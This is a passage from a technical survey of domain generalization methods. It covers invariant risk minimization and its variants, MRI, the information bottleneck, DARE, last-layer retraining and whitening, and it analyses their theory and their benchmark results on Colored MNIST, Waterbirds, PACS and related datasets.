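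On the training data, this model nearly always agrees with the invariant target. For unit variance and balls of squared radius ε·d_e, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, p is about four in a million. The penalty shrinks with p², and the number of samples needed to distinguish this model from the target grows exponentially with d_e.

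In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls and the model behaves like ERM. The new mean only has to be somewhat farther from the training means than they typically are from each other. If the environmental features in the new environment point strongly enough to the wrong class, the error exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. This bound also assumes that ERM's weights on the environmental features work reasonably well in each training environment, as they usually do when people use IRM.

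The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find one. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, red and green digits appear in every environment, including the test one, so a model has no unfamiliar region in which to switch rules. The construction is also not specific to IRM's penalty, because any penalty computed from training data barely constrains what a model does where there is almost no training data. For example, the model's error rate can differ between training environments only through the share p outside the balls, so a penalty on the variance of that error is at most p²/4.

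Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, replied with a different penalty. They trace the problem to the Gram matrix G = E[ΦΦᵀ], which records how large the features are and how they vary together. In the construction above, the environmental outputs are almost always zero, so some eigenvalues of G are tiny. For squared error, the two penalties are, up to a constant factor:

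IRMv1: ‖G(w − wᵉ)‖²

IRMv2: ‖G^{1/2}(w − wᵉ)‖²

Here wᵉ is the best classifier for environment e. Multiplying by G nearly removes any mismatch along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue, while multiplying by G's square root removes less of it. The new penalty equals the extra error in environment e from using the shared classifier instead of wᵉ. IRMv2 also recomputes the best shared classifier during training instead of fixing it at 1.0.

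The gain against this counterexample is limited. The environmental outputs matter only on a share p of the examples, so the extra error should be of order p, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is of order p². At four in a million, p is much larger than p², but a training procedure could easily overlook either. Khezeli and colleagues' proof that an exactly invariant classifier recovers the invariant features covers only linear representations and squared error, and it requires more environments than environmental dimensions. But their penalty succeeded on a synthetic version of the cow-and-camel problem where IRMv1 and ERM performed close to chance.

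### The gap between IRM and its linear form

Full IRM tests whether any function of the features would predict better than the shared classifier in some environment. IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them. Every predictor that passes the full test also passes the rescaling test, but Kamath and colleagues found predictors that pass only the rescaling test.

Their example is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST described earlier. This time the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases instead of 25%. The color disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test time. The table gives the exact solutions, with loss measured as half the squared error. "Linear IRM" is the limit that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight grows.

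| Method | Prediction when digit and color both indicate +1 | Prediction when digit indicates +1 and color −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM does worse at test than ERM, which has no penalty at all. (The ERM predictions in the table actually work out to a test loss of 0.30, slightly above the published 0.28, but the order of the methods is the same.)

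The algebra, which Léon Bottou contributed, is short. Write the prediction as w₁·digit + w₂·color. Let a = 0.8 be the correlation between digit and label, and let b be the correlation between color and label, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. A predictor passes the rescaling test if

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

For this to hold at both values of b, the terms containing b must match, so 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the zero rule or the invariant rule w₁ = 0.8. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, and then w₂ is +0.331 or −0.331. Of these four rules, the one with w₂ = +0.331 has the lowest training loss, so linear IRM selects it. ERM gives color a weight of only 0.246, so the penalty increases the model's reliance on color by about a third.

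Adding more environments of this kind would not help, because the surviving rules satisfy the equation for every value of b. Linear IRM selects the same rule however many there are, as long as the color disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of cases in each. The extra rules exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, meaning the digit disagrees with the label in fewer than 14.6% of cases (or more than 85.4%). The original Colored MNIST used 25%, so IRMv1's success there depended on what happens to be a noise level at which the extra rules do not exist. With the logistic loss, a similar failure appears when the digit disagrees with the label in fewer than 7.7% of cases.

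All three trained rules choose the class indicated by the digit, so each has a 10% error rate in every environment. The failure is in the predictions' confidence, which accuracy does not measure but which matters to anyone who uses the predictions as probabilities.

The failure is also milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained the original Colored MNIST architecture with these noise levels, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 looked worse than ERM mainly in a network that processed shape and color separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem. On the original noise levels, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM, but choosing settings by training performance alone would have selected a model with a higher test loss than the zero rule. Arjovsky and colleagues had used test results to help choose their settings.

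*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) explains the gap and proposes a way around it. Full IRM makes environments agree indirectly, by requiring the average label, given a prediction o, to equal the same fixed function of o in every environment. In the linear form with squared error, this requirement weakens to E[oy] = E[o²], and E[o²] can differ between environments. Under the bad rule above, both sides equal 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other, so the rule meets the requirement in each environment even though the two do not agree.

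An alternative called MRI compares environments directly. It requires the average prediction within each class to be the same in every environment, and its practical form requires E[oy] to be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem, this means that a·w₁ + b·w₂ must not change with b, so w₂ must be zero. Minimizing the training loss then gives w₁ = 0.8, the invariant rule. The Gram-matrix penalty would not achieve this. Rescaling the bad rule cannot reduce its error in either environment, so IRMv2 also assigns that rule a penalty of zero.

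For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes every spurious feature when environments outnumber spurious dimensions and their statistics are in general position. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian features, and with squared error the problem has a single optimum instead of several. However, MRI doesn't reduce the number of environments needed. In the earlier case with means (2, 1) and (1, 2), the sum of the two features also passes the MRI test.

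Unlike IRM, MRI also requires the class proportions and the distribution of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The two-hospital regression that motivated IRM does not meet this condition. The average product of X₁ and Y is 10 in one hospital and 20 in the other, so MRI rejects X₁ even though it causes Y. The only linear rules that satisfy MRI's constraint are uncorrelated with Y, and the best of them always predicts zero. MRI therefore suits problems in which the mix of cases is stable and only the misleading cues vary.

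Some of IRMv1's poor results come from the optimizer. Huh and Baidya compared the usual penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that accumulates the remaining violations during training and so doesn't need a very large penalty weight. On the original Colored MNIST, this raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66%, about level with MRI's 65%. On a version with less label noise, the two had similar accuracy (91% and 90%), but IRMv1's test loss was 0.47 and MRI's was 0.29. As in the two-bit problem, IRMv1 still relied on color even though its accuracy didn't show it.

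### When the invariant features determine the label

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue that even a perfect measure of invariance would not be enough for many classification tasks. They call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. In Colored MNIST the digit is only partially informative, because the color is based on the label after some labels have been flipped. People who label animal photographs normally look at the animal and ignore the background, so Ahuja and colleagues regard most human-labeled datasets as fully informative.

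Training data may not determine where a classifier's boundary should lie. In linear regression, examples with different inputs fix a slope, and the line then gives a prediction for any input, however extreme. But suppose a classifier is trained on cows that all have a shape score below 1 and camels that all score above 2. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 fits perfectly, so the training data cannot determine the label of an animal that scores 1.5 in another country. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that if the training values of the invariant features are bounded and the true boundary runs through a gap between the classes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible worst-case error. Such a guarantee also requires the invariant features in new environments to stay within the range covered in training, a condition known as support overlap.

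Even with that assumption, IRM may keep the background. Suppose shape and background are each 0 or 1, the label equals the shape, and the background usually matches it. A rule that predicts "camel" when shape + 0.9 × background exceeds 0.95 is right for all four combinations, so it has zero error in every environment. No other classifier can beat it in any of them, so it satisfies IRM's constraint under the 0–1 loss that the theorems use. Even infinitely many such environments would not exclude it. If the background later takes the value −1, the total for a camel drops to 0.1 and the rule predicts "cow".

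The same rule does no harm as long as the background is always 0 or 1. This matches the theorem that ERM and IRM both succeed if training covered every combination of invariant and spurious features that will occur, and both fail if the spurious features leave their training range. Invariance gives IRM no advantage in either case, which is consistent with the earlier Colored MNIST experiment with clean labels, where ERM beat IRM.

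Ahuja and colleagues answer their own criticism with an information bottleneck, which requires the representation to keep as little information about the input as accurate prediction allows. If the background matches the shape 90% of the time, the two together carry about 1.47 bits. Shape and background each carry 1 bit alone, but only shape gives zero error, so the bottleneck selects shape. In practice, they add the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 objective as a second penalty, because the variance sets an upper limit on the output's entropy and is much easier to compute.

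The information bottleneck cannot replace the invariance condition. Suppose the label depends on two independent coin flips plus some noise, and a spurious feature copies the label with less noise than that. The spurious feature predicts the label better than the coin flips do and carries one bit instead of two, so the bottleneck selects it. The invariance condition rules it out because its noise level changes between environments.

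Their main theorem covers both situations. In classification with fully informative features, plain ERM and IRM fail, but adding the bottleneck to either one solves the problem. This requires that the classes are separated by a gap, that the invariant features overlap, and that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise with mean zero. In linear regression with partially informative features, IRM succeeds with or without the bottleneck if there are more than twice as many environments as input dimensions, while ERM fails with or without it. Of the four methods, only IRM with the bottleneck works in both situations.

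The experiments support this in part. On a version of Colored MNIST with fully informative digits, ERM reached 60.3% accuracy and IRM 61.5%, and adding the bottleneck raised both to 71.8%. On a synthetic cow-and-camel task with three environments, the bottleneck reduced IRM's error from 45% to zero. But with six environments, IRM with the bottleneck still had an error of 43%, against 2% for ERM with the bottleneck, so a second penalty may bring its own tuning problems. Ahuja and colleagues also acknowledge that their method includes the IRMv1 penalty and is therefore open to the same criticisms. Their theory is for linear models, and extending it would require recovering the hidden features from a non-linear mixture.

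### Problems that a perfect penalty would leave

Real samples are never exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments. When the digit disagrees with the label in 25% of cases in each environment, both forms of IRM find the invariant rule. They then change the rates slightly, as sampling might, so that the digit disagrees with the label in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of cases. Linear IRM now returns the zero rule, because no useful predictor is exactly invariant. IRMv1 tolerates the change while its penalty weight is moderate, but abruptly switches to the zero rule as the weight increases. A developer therefore needs a weight large enough to suppress the unstable cue but not so large that it suppresses everything, and nobody had a principled method for choosing it.

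There can also be several invariant rules. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem in which two features each have a stable relation to the label, but the second feature varies more in some environments than in others. A rule based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while a rule based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, full IRM chooses the second rule, even though its worst-case loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than predicting zero. Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would prevent this failure, but it would also rule out any problem in which class proportions change.

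A relation that holds throughout training may stop holding later. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, environments lie along a continuous path. On the first quarter of the path, only the color's reliability changes. After that, the digit's reliability starts to change instead. A learner with infinitely many environments from the first quarter would wrongly conclude that the digit is stable. They show that this cannot happen if the probabilities vary analytically along the path, meaning that their behavior on any small stretch determines the rest. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are then enough for full IRM to identify every invariant rule. For the linear form, their proof needs a continuous range of environments. Analytic variation is a strong assumption about unseen environments, and the training data cannot confirm it.

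## The case that ERM already learns good enough features

IRM and its repairs change how developers train the whole network, which makes sense if ERM learns the wrong features. In 2022, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested another explanation, that ERM may learn useful features but weight them badly in the final classifier. If so, developers need a better method only for the last linear layer and can keep the rest of the ERM network.

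### A classifier that has seen the test domain

The test used DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks in which a model trains on several domains and then classifies pictures from a new one. In the PACS benchmark, for example, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Rosenfeld and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network pretrained on a large photo collection, and fine-tuned it with ERM on the training domains. They then froze its features and fitted a new linear classifier on data from all the domains, including the test domain. They call this step "cheating" because a developer would not have data from the test domain, but they scored the classifier only on pictures that were not used in training.

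The cheating classifier beat the best methods of the time by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The extra data would have helped little if the frozen features had lacked the information the new domain requires. The classifier usually came close to a whole network trained on all the domains, including the test domain, and sometimes beat it, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

The number of features alone does not explain this success. A linear classifier with enough features can fit almost any labels, whatever the features represent, so the researchers also fitted the cheating classifier on the pretrained network without any fine-tuning. That network has the same number of features, but the classifier did worse on it, which means that fine-tuning with ERM had added something useful. The number of features still matters somewhat. When the researchers compressed the features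 into far fewer dimensions, the cheating classifier's advantage over ordinary ERM shrank.

### Adjusting features instead of discarding them

A feature can carry the same information in every domain but in different forms. Suppose the severity of an illness is the sum of two test results, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One hospital records B as it is, and another records 3B because its machine uses a different scale. The best weight on the recorded value is 1 in the first hospital and 1/3 in the second. A rule that has to be optimal on every scale must ignore B, so its mean squared error is 1. But dividing each hospital's recorded values by their standard deviation would recover B and remove the error.

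Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), the method that Rosenfeld and colleagues propose, does this for all the frozen features at once. For a domain e whose features have mean μₑ and covariance matrix Σₑ, it multiplies the features x by Σₑ^(−1/2). This operation, called whitening, gives every feature a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between features. Whitening normally subtracts the mean as well, but nobody knows the mean of a future domain, and guessing it from the training domains gave much worse results. DARE leaves the mean in and requires it to have no effect on the output:

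minimize over β: Σₑ E[ℓ(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)x, y)]

subject to: softmax(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)μₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k), for every e in 𝓔_tr

Here β is the linear classifier, k is the number of classes, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. Under the constraint, an example exactly at its domain's mean gets the same probability for every class, so the mean adds an equal amount to every class's score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum as it can with IRM. In practice the constraint becomes a penalty, and any penalty weight of 1 or more gave almost the same accuracy.

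The covariance of a new domain is also unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. In the hospital example, it multiplies the recorded value by 2/3, the average of 1 and 1/3. If a new hospital records 2B, DARE turns this into 1.33B, with a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 1 for ignoring B. If the hospital records 3B, both approaches have an error of 1. At 6B, DARE's error is 9, much worse than ignoring B. Adjustment therefore works better when new domains are similar in scale to the training domains, while invariance protects against larger changes.

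The theory behind DARE has a similar restriction. It assumes that the label depends on a hidden representation in the same way in every domain, and that each domain's features are a linear transformation of that representation. Under these assumptions, DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error against an adversary who chooses how the new domain differs. The adversary can shift the new domain's mean, up to some limit, in directions where the training means differ, but can introduce only limited variation in other directions. The linear assumption is plausible only if ERM has already learned the necessary nonlinear transformation of the inputs.

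DARE also discards some information, because its constraint removes the directions in which the domain means vary. This can hurt predictions when class proportions differ between domains. If one hospital has many more ill patients than another, the means differ along the direction that separates ill patients from healthy ones, and the constraint restricts the use of that direction.

On real images, whitening did bring the domains closer together. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the best linear classifier for each domain separately and measured how well the classifiers' directions agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On VLCS, which combines four photo datasets, whitening raised the average agreement from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72. On PACS, agreement rose from around 0.8 to 0.9. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) also finds fault with the linear classifier, but for a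 different reason. It argues that pictures of one class can form several clusters when they come from different domains, and that a linear classifier suits only one cluster per class.

### Invariance methods on frozen features

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared five ways of fitting a linear classifier on the same ERM features, this time without any data from the test domain. Besides ERM, IRM and DARE, they tested group DRO, a form of robust optimization that minimizes the worst error in any domain, and a reweighted ERM that stops large domains from dominating. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the test domains. Office-Home and DomainNet contain pictures of objects in several styles, such as clip art and photographs.

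| Method | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| Group DRO | 67.3% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 40.2% |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

In earlier tests that trained the whole network, IRM and group DRO had been 5 to 10 points less accurate than ERM on some DomainNet domains. On frozen features, IRM beat ERM by about 2 points on DomainNet and 1 point on Office-Home. Either these methods learn worse features than ERM when they control the whole network, or they are too hard to optimize there. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that when invariance methods do help, they probably do so by finding a better linear classifier. (Grunenwald and colleagues later compared IRM and ERM on frozen text features.)

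IRM's gain may have little to do with invariance, however. Reweighted ERM, which has no invariance penalty, did almost exactly as well. IRM's accuracy also tended to fall as its penalty weight rose, the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty were responsible. DARE had the largest gain, 3.2 points on Office-Home, but neither DARE nor IRM beat ERM on VLCS. None of these methods came near the gain of 10 to 15 points from access to the test domain.

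### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They studied datasets in which a misleading cue accompanies most, but not all, examples of a class. One is Waterbirds, made by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

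An ERM network trained on such pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against gray. Even a network whose training data contained no exceptions scored 94% on gray backgrounds and 38.4% on ordinary ones. Both networks could recognize the birds, but their final layers gave the background too much weight.

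Waterbirds networks start from pretrained features, so the researchers also trained small networks on artificial images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen features could still identify the lower object when that object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much less well with cars and trucks, which are far harder to recognize than digits. ERM can therefore fail to learn a difficult feature if an easy one already predicts every label. Chen and colleagues study such failures in more detail.

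The researchers based a method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), on this diagnosis. DFR trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with average accuracies in parentheses.

| Task and misleading cue | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
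| CelebA, hair color: gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs: negation words | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments, toxicity: mentions of identity groups | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

DFR roughly matched group DRO, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. But a new last layer cannot correct every bias. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

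*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) used DFR to test whether robust training methods learn better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After both models had their last layer retrained, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after this retraining. The comparison did not include IRM, so it supports the argument about invariance training only by analogy.

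The same study's Waterbirds results weaken the claim that ERM is the source of the good features. A pretrained ResNet-50 not fine-tuned on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, and fine-tuning with ERM raised this only to 92.9%. Fine-tuning consistently helped on the other image datasets, which is closer to what Rosenfeld and colleagues found in their control. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

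Better pretraining can also raise accuracy in new domains without any change to the classifier. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained by ordinary pooled ERM on PACS had an average accuracy of 87.6% with features from a small version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and 98.6% with features from a large version of CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions. Rosenfeld and colleagues' ERM classifier had scored 83.9% on its ResNet-50 features. The experiments differ in other ways, and CLIP's training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, but the gap in accuracy suggests that features were still a large part of the problem in 2022.

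### What the last layer loses

Last-layer retraining can only change the weight of each feature, so it works poorly if a single feature mixes a useful cue with a misleading one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found such features in a network that classifies skin lesions (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). In their data, nearly half of the benign cases had a colored patch stuck to the skin, but no malignant case in the training data had one. DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

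The retrained classifier ignored about 96% of the features, including many that responded mainly to patches. Some of the remaining features responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. This evidence comes from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a feature. Le and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may be inaccurate.

Useful information can also disappear before it reaches the last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze a network and used data from the shifted distribution to fit linear classifiers on features from different depths. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on three other datasets. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. The Rosenfeld experiment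 may therefore understate what an ERM network has learned, at least for ResNets. The features just below the classifier, which DARE and DFR use, are also not always the best ones to keep.

### What training data can reveal about the right weights

The main objection to the frozen-feature experiment is that its classifier was trained using data from the test domain. The experiment shows that some linear classifier on ERM's features works well there, but not that anyone could find that classifier from the training domains alone.

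In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose a network's features contain both the color of the ground and the shape of the animal. On pooled data from the two training countries, a classifier that can use only one of them uses color, which is right slightly more often. Adding an equal amount of data from the third country, where color usually gives the wrong answer, lowers color's pooled accuracy from 85% to 60%, so the classifier switches to shape, at 80%. The features stay the same, and only the added data changes which one the classifier uses. IRM is meant to select shape without that data. Something like IRM is therefore still needed even with good features, though perhaps only for the last layer.

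DFR has a milder form of this advantage because its balanced held-out set breaks the link between the misleading cue and the label, though it needs no data from a new domain. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this balance matters by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It brought no improvement over ERM when the two were equally balanced, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

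Instead of using group labels, some methods give more weight to held-out examples that the ERM model gets wrong. Hill and colleagues argue that this works because those examples come disproportionately from minority groups, so the weighting indirectly balances the groups. The data must include at least a few minority examples, such as waterbirds photographed on land. These methods can't give more weight to a domain that is missing from the data, such as sketches when a developer has only photographs and paintings.

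Even when a network represents the same information in two domains, a classifier fitted in one may not work well in the other. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested this with the vision model DINOv3 on two simulated worlds drawn in different visual styles. Linear models estimated hidden variables, such as the positions of animals, from the frozen features. The correlation between estimated and true values averaged 0.91 when the models were fitted and tested on the same style, but only 0.65 when they were fitted on one style and tested on the other. This drop remained even though the researchers had subtracted each world's average features.

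*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection. Standard training of a linear classifier penalizes large weights, which favors features with high variance. To change the output by a given amount, a feature with a variance of 100 needs a weight only a tenth as large as a feature with a variance of 1, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. If the misleading cue has high variance, the classifier will tend to rely on it. Whitening removes this preference by giving all features the same variance. Unlike DARE, the method whitens all the training data together and doesn't need to know which domain an example came from.

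On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without group labels or balanced data. It also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may be partly needed to classify the sentences correctly. Whitening can therefore improve the choice of weights without data from the test distribution, but Holstege and colleagues assume that high-variance features are the misleading ones, which the training data alone cannot confirm.

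## The case that the order of feature learning decides the outcome

Frozen features show what a network has learned by the end of training, while Chen and colleagues study how the network learns them. In their account, ERM learns invariant and spurious features at different speeds, and the effect of an invariance penalty depends on how well the network has learned the invariant features when the penalty starts.

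### A network with two features

Their data are a stripped-down Colored MNIST. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two patches:

x₁ = y·Rad(α)·v₁ + y·Rad(β)·v₂

x₂ = ξ

Rad(α) is −1 with probability α and +1 otherwise, and ξ is random noise. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The invariant feature v₁ corresponds to the digit's shape and disagrees with the label at the same rate, α, in every environment. The spurious feature v₂ corresponds to color and disagrees with the label at a rate, β, that varies between environments. The main case uses the original Colored MNIST rates, with α = 0.25 and β equal to 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other.

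The network has two layers. The first contains filters that respond to the patches, and the second adds up their outputs with fixed weights, so training changes only the filters. Each filter is the sum of its starting value, an amount of v₁, an amount of v₂ and noise from individual training examples. The amounts of v₁ and v₂ are called the invariant and spurious coefficients, and they measure how well the network has learned each feature.

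For the main theorem the activation is linear, meaning that filter outputs pass on unchanged. One step of ERM training then changes the coefficients in proportion to two averages:

change in the invariant coefficient ∝ average of Rad(α)·q

change in the spurious coefficient ∝ average of Rad(β)·q

Here q is the probability the network currently gives to the wrong label. An example raises a feature's coefficient if the feature agrees with the label and lowers it otherwise, and the example's effect is largest when q is close to 1. At the start, q is about 1/2 for every example. Rad(α) averages 0.5 and Rad(β) averages 0.7, so the color coefficient grows 1.4 times as fast as the shape coefficient.

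The theorem extends this to all of training. If both features agree with the label more often than not, and color more often than shape, color gains more than shape at every step. This requires enough data, little noise, small initial weights and a suitable learning rate. The proof tracks the sum and the difference of the two coefficients. The difference depends only on examples where shape and color conflict. Color is right in 65% of these, so the difference grows until the effect of those examples balances the effect of the 35% where shape is right.

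With unlimited data, the network's output ends up weighting shape by log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and color by log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The output therefore follows color whenever the two disagree, but the network has still learned a good deal about shape. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why last-layer retraining works so well on ERM networks.

### Adding the penalty early or late

A network with small random initial weights starts close to predicting zero for every input, which has no IRMv1 penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty weight λ keeps it there, with the penalty falling towards zero while the coefficients of both features stay negligible. The result holds for any number of environments and for smooth nonlinear activations. In their simulation with λ = 10⁸, the network learned neither feature.

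Starting the penalty after ERM has converged gives a different result. At the ERM weights above, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is −0.058 in the environment where color is more reliable and +0.058 in the other. These values cancel in the ERM loss but not in the penalty, as in the two-hospital example. Chen and colleagues prove that the next training step raises the invariant coefficient and lowers the spurious one. With these numbers, color falls about twice as fast as shape rises.

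They also consider a network that has learned color but almost nothing about shape, and conclude that the next IRMv1 step weakens shape further. This depends on how well the network has learned color, which they do not specify. Suppose the weight on shape is zero. If the weight on color is 1, their update formula reduces the shape weight once λ exceeds about 8. But if the color weight is 1.73, where ERM would settle if color were the only feature, the formula increases the shape weight. The sign changes at a color weight of about 1.55. Below that, the predictions are underconfident in both environments, or nearly so, and shrinking them is the quickest way to lower the penalty. The result therefore applies to a network that switched to IRMv1 too early, before it had finished learning color, the easier feature.

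The proofs for pretrained networks cover a single training step at these noise rates. The evidence for the rest of training comes from simulations.

The correction also depends on how much the environments differ. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the IRMv1 penalty can stay small for a spurious representation when the training environments are very similar. In the two-feature model, suppose color disagrees with the label in 14% and 16% of cases instead of 10% and 20%. ERM learns the same weights, but the derivatives are a fifth as large and the penalty's push away from color is a twenty-fifth as strong.

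### Why simple features come first

In the two-feature model, shape and color are equally easy to detect and differ only in how well they predict the label. Real features also differ in difficulty. Arjovsky and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2019:

Y = 10⁶·X₁·a₁

X₂ = 10⁶·Y·a₂ᵀ·e

The vectors a₁ and a₂ have length 1, and e is 1 in one environment and 10 in the other. The input has twice as many components as there are samples, so many rules can fit the data. Predicting Y from its cause, X₁, takes a weight vector of length 10⁶, while predicting it from its effect, X₂, takes one of length 10⁻⁶ in the first environment and 10⁻⁷ in the second. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, so its inductive bias favors X₂. An invariance method has a reason to reject X₂ because the best weight on it changes tenfold between environments.

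How hard a feature is to learn can matter even when the invariant feature correlates better with the label. Chen and colleagues also ran Colored MNIST with the noise rates from Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example, where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, more often than color does. The two-feature theory predicts that the shape feature will grow faster here, but ERM reached only 73.8% test accuracy, compared with 86.6% for an oracle network trained without the color cue. The ERM network was evidently still relying on color, probably because color is much easier to read from the pixels.

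*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a setting where the spurious feature is easier to learn than the features that determine the label. Both layers of the network are trained, and its ReLU activations make it nonlinear by replacing negative values with zero. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither value predicts the label on its own, so no linear rule can use them. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a small share of examples.

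The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies most examples confidently, so those examples contribute little to further training, and the XOR feature stays suppressed. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of exceptions shrinks quickly enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to zero on the exceptions. This happens even with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

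Preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR if the share of exceptions stays constant. It also keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. Whether ERM's features are good enough may therefore depend on how many exceptions the training data contain and how long training lasts. The study doesn't use an invariance penalty, so it supports the first half of the argument, which concerns ERM, but doesn't test the second.

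The order in which a network learns features doesn't reveal which of them is invariant. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) tested PI, a method that discards the first feature learned as a presumed shortcut and uses the second. PI scored 70.9% on Colored MNIST but 51.0% on a version where shape predicts the label better than color does.

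### Building richer features

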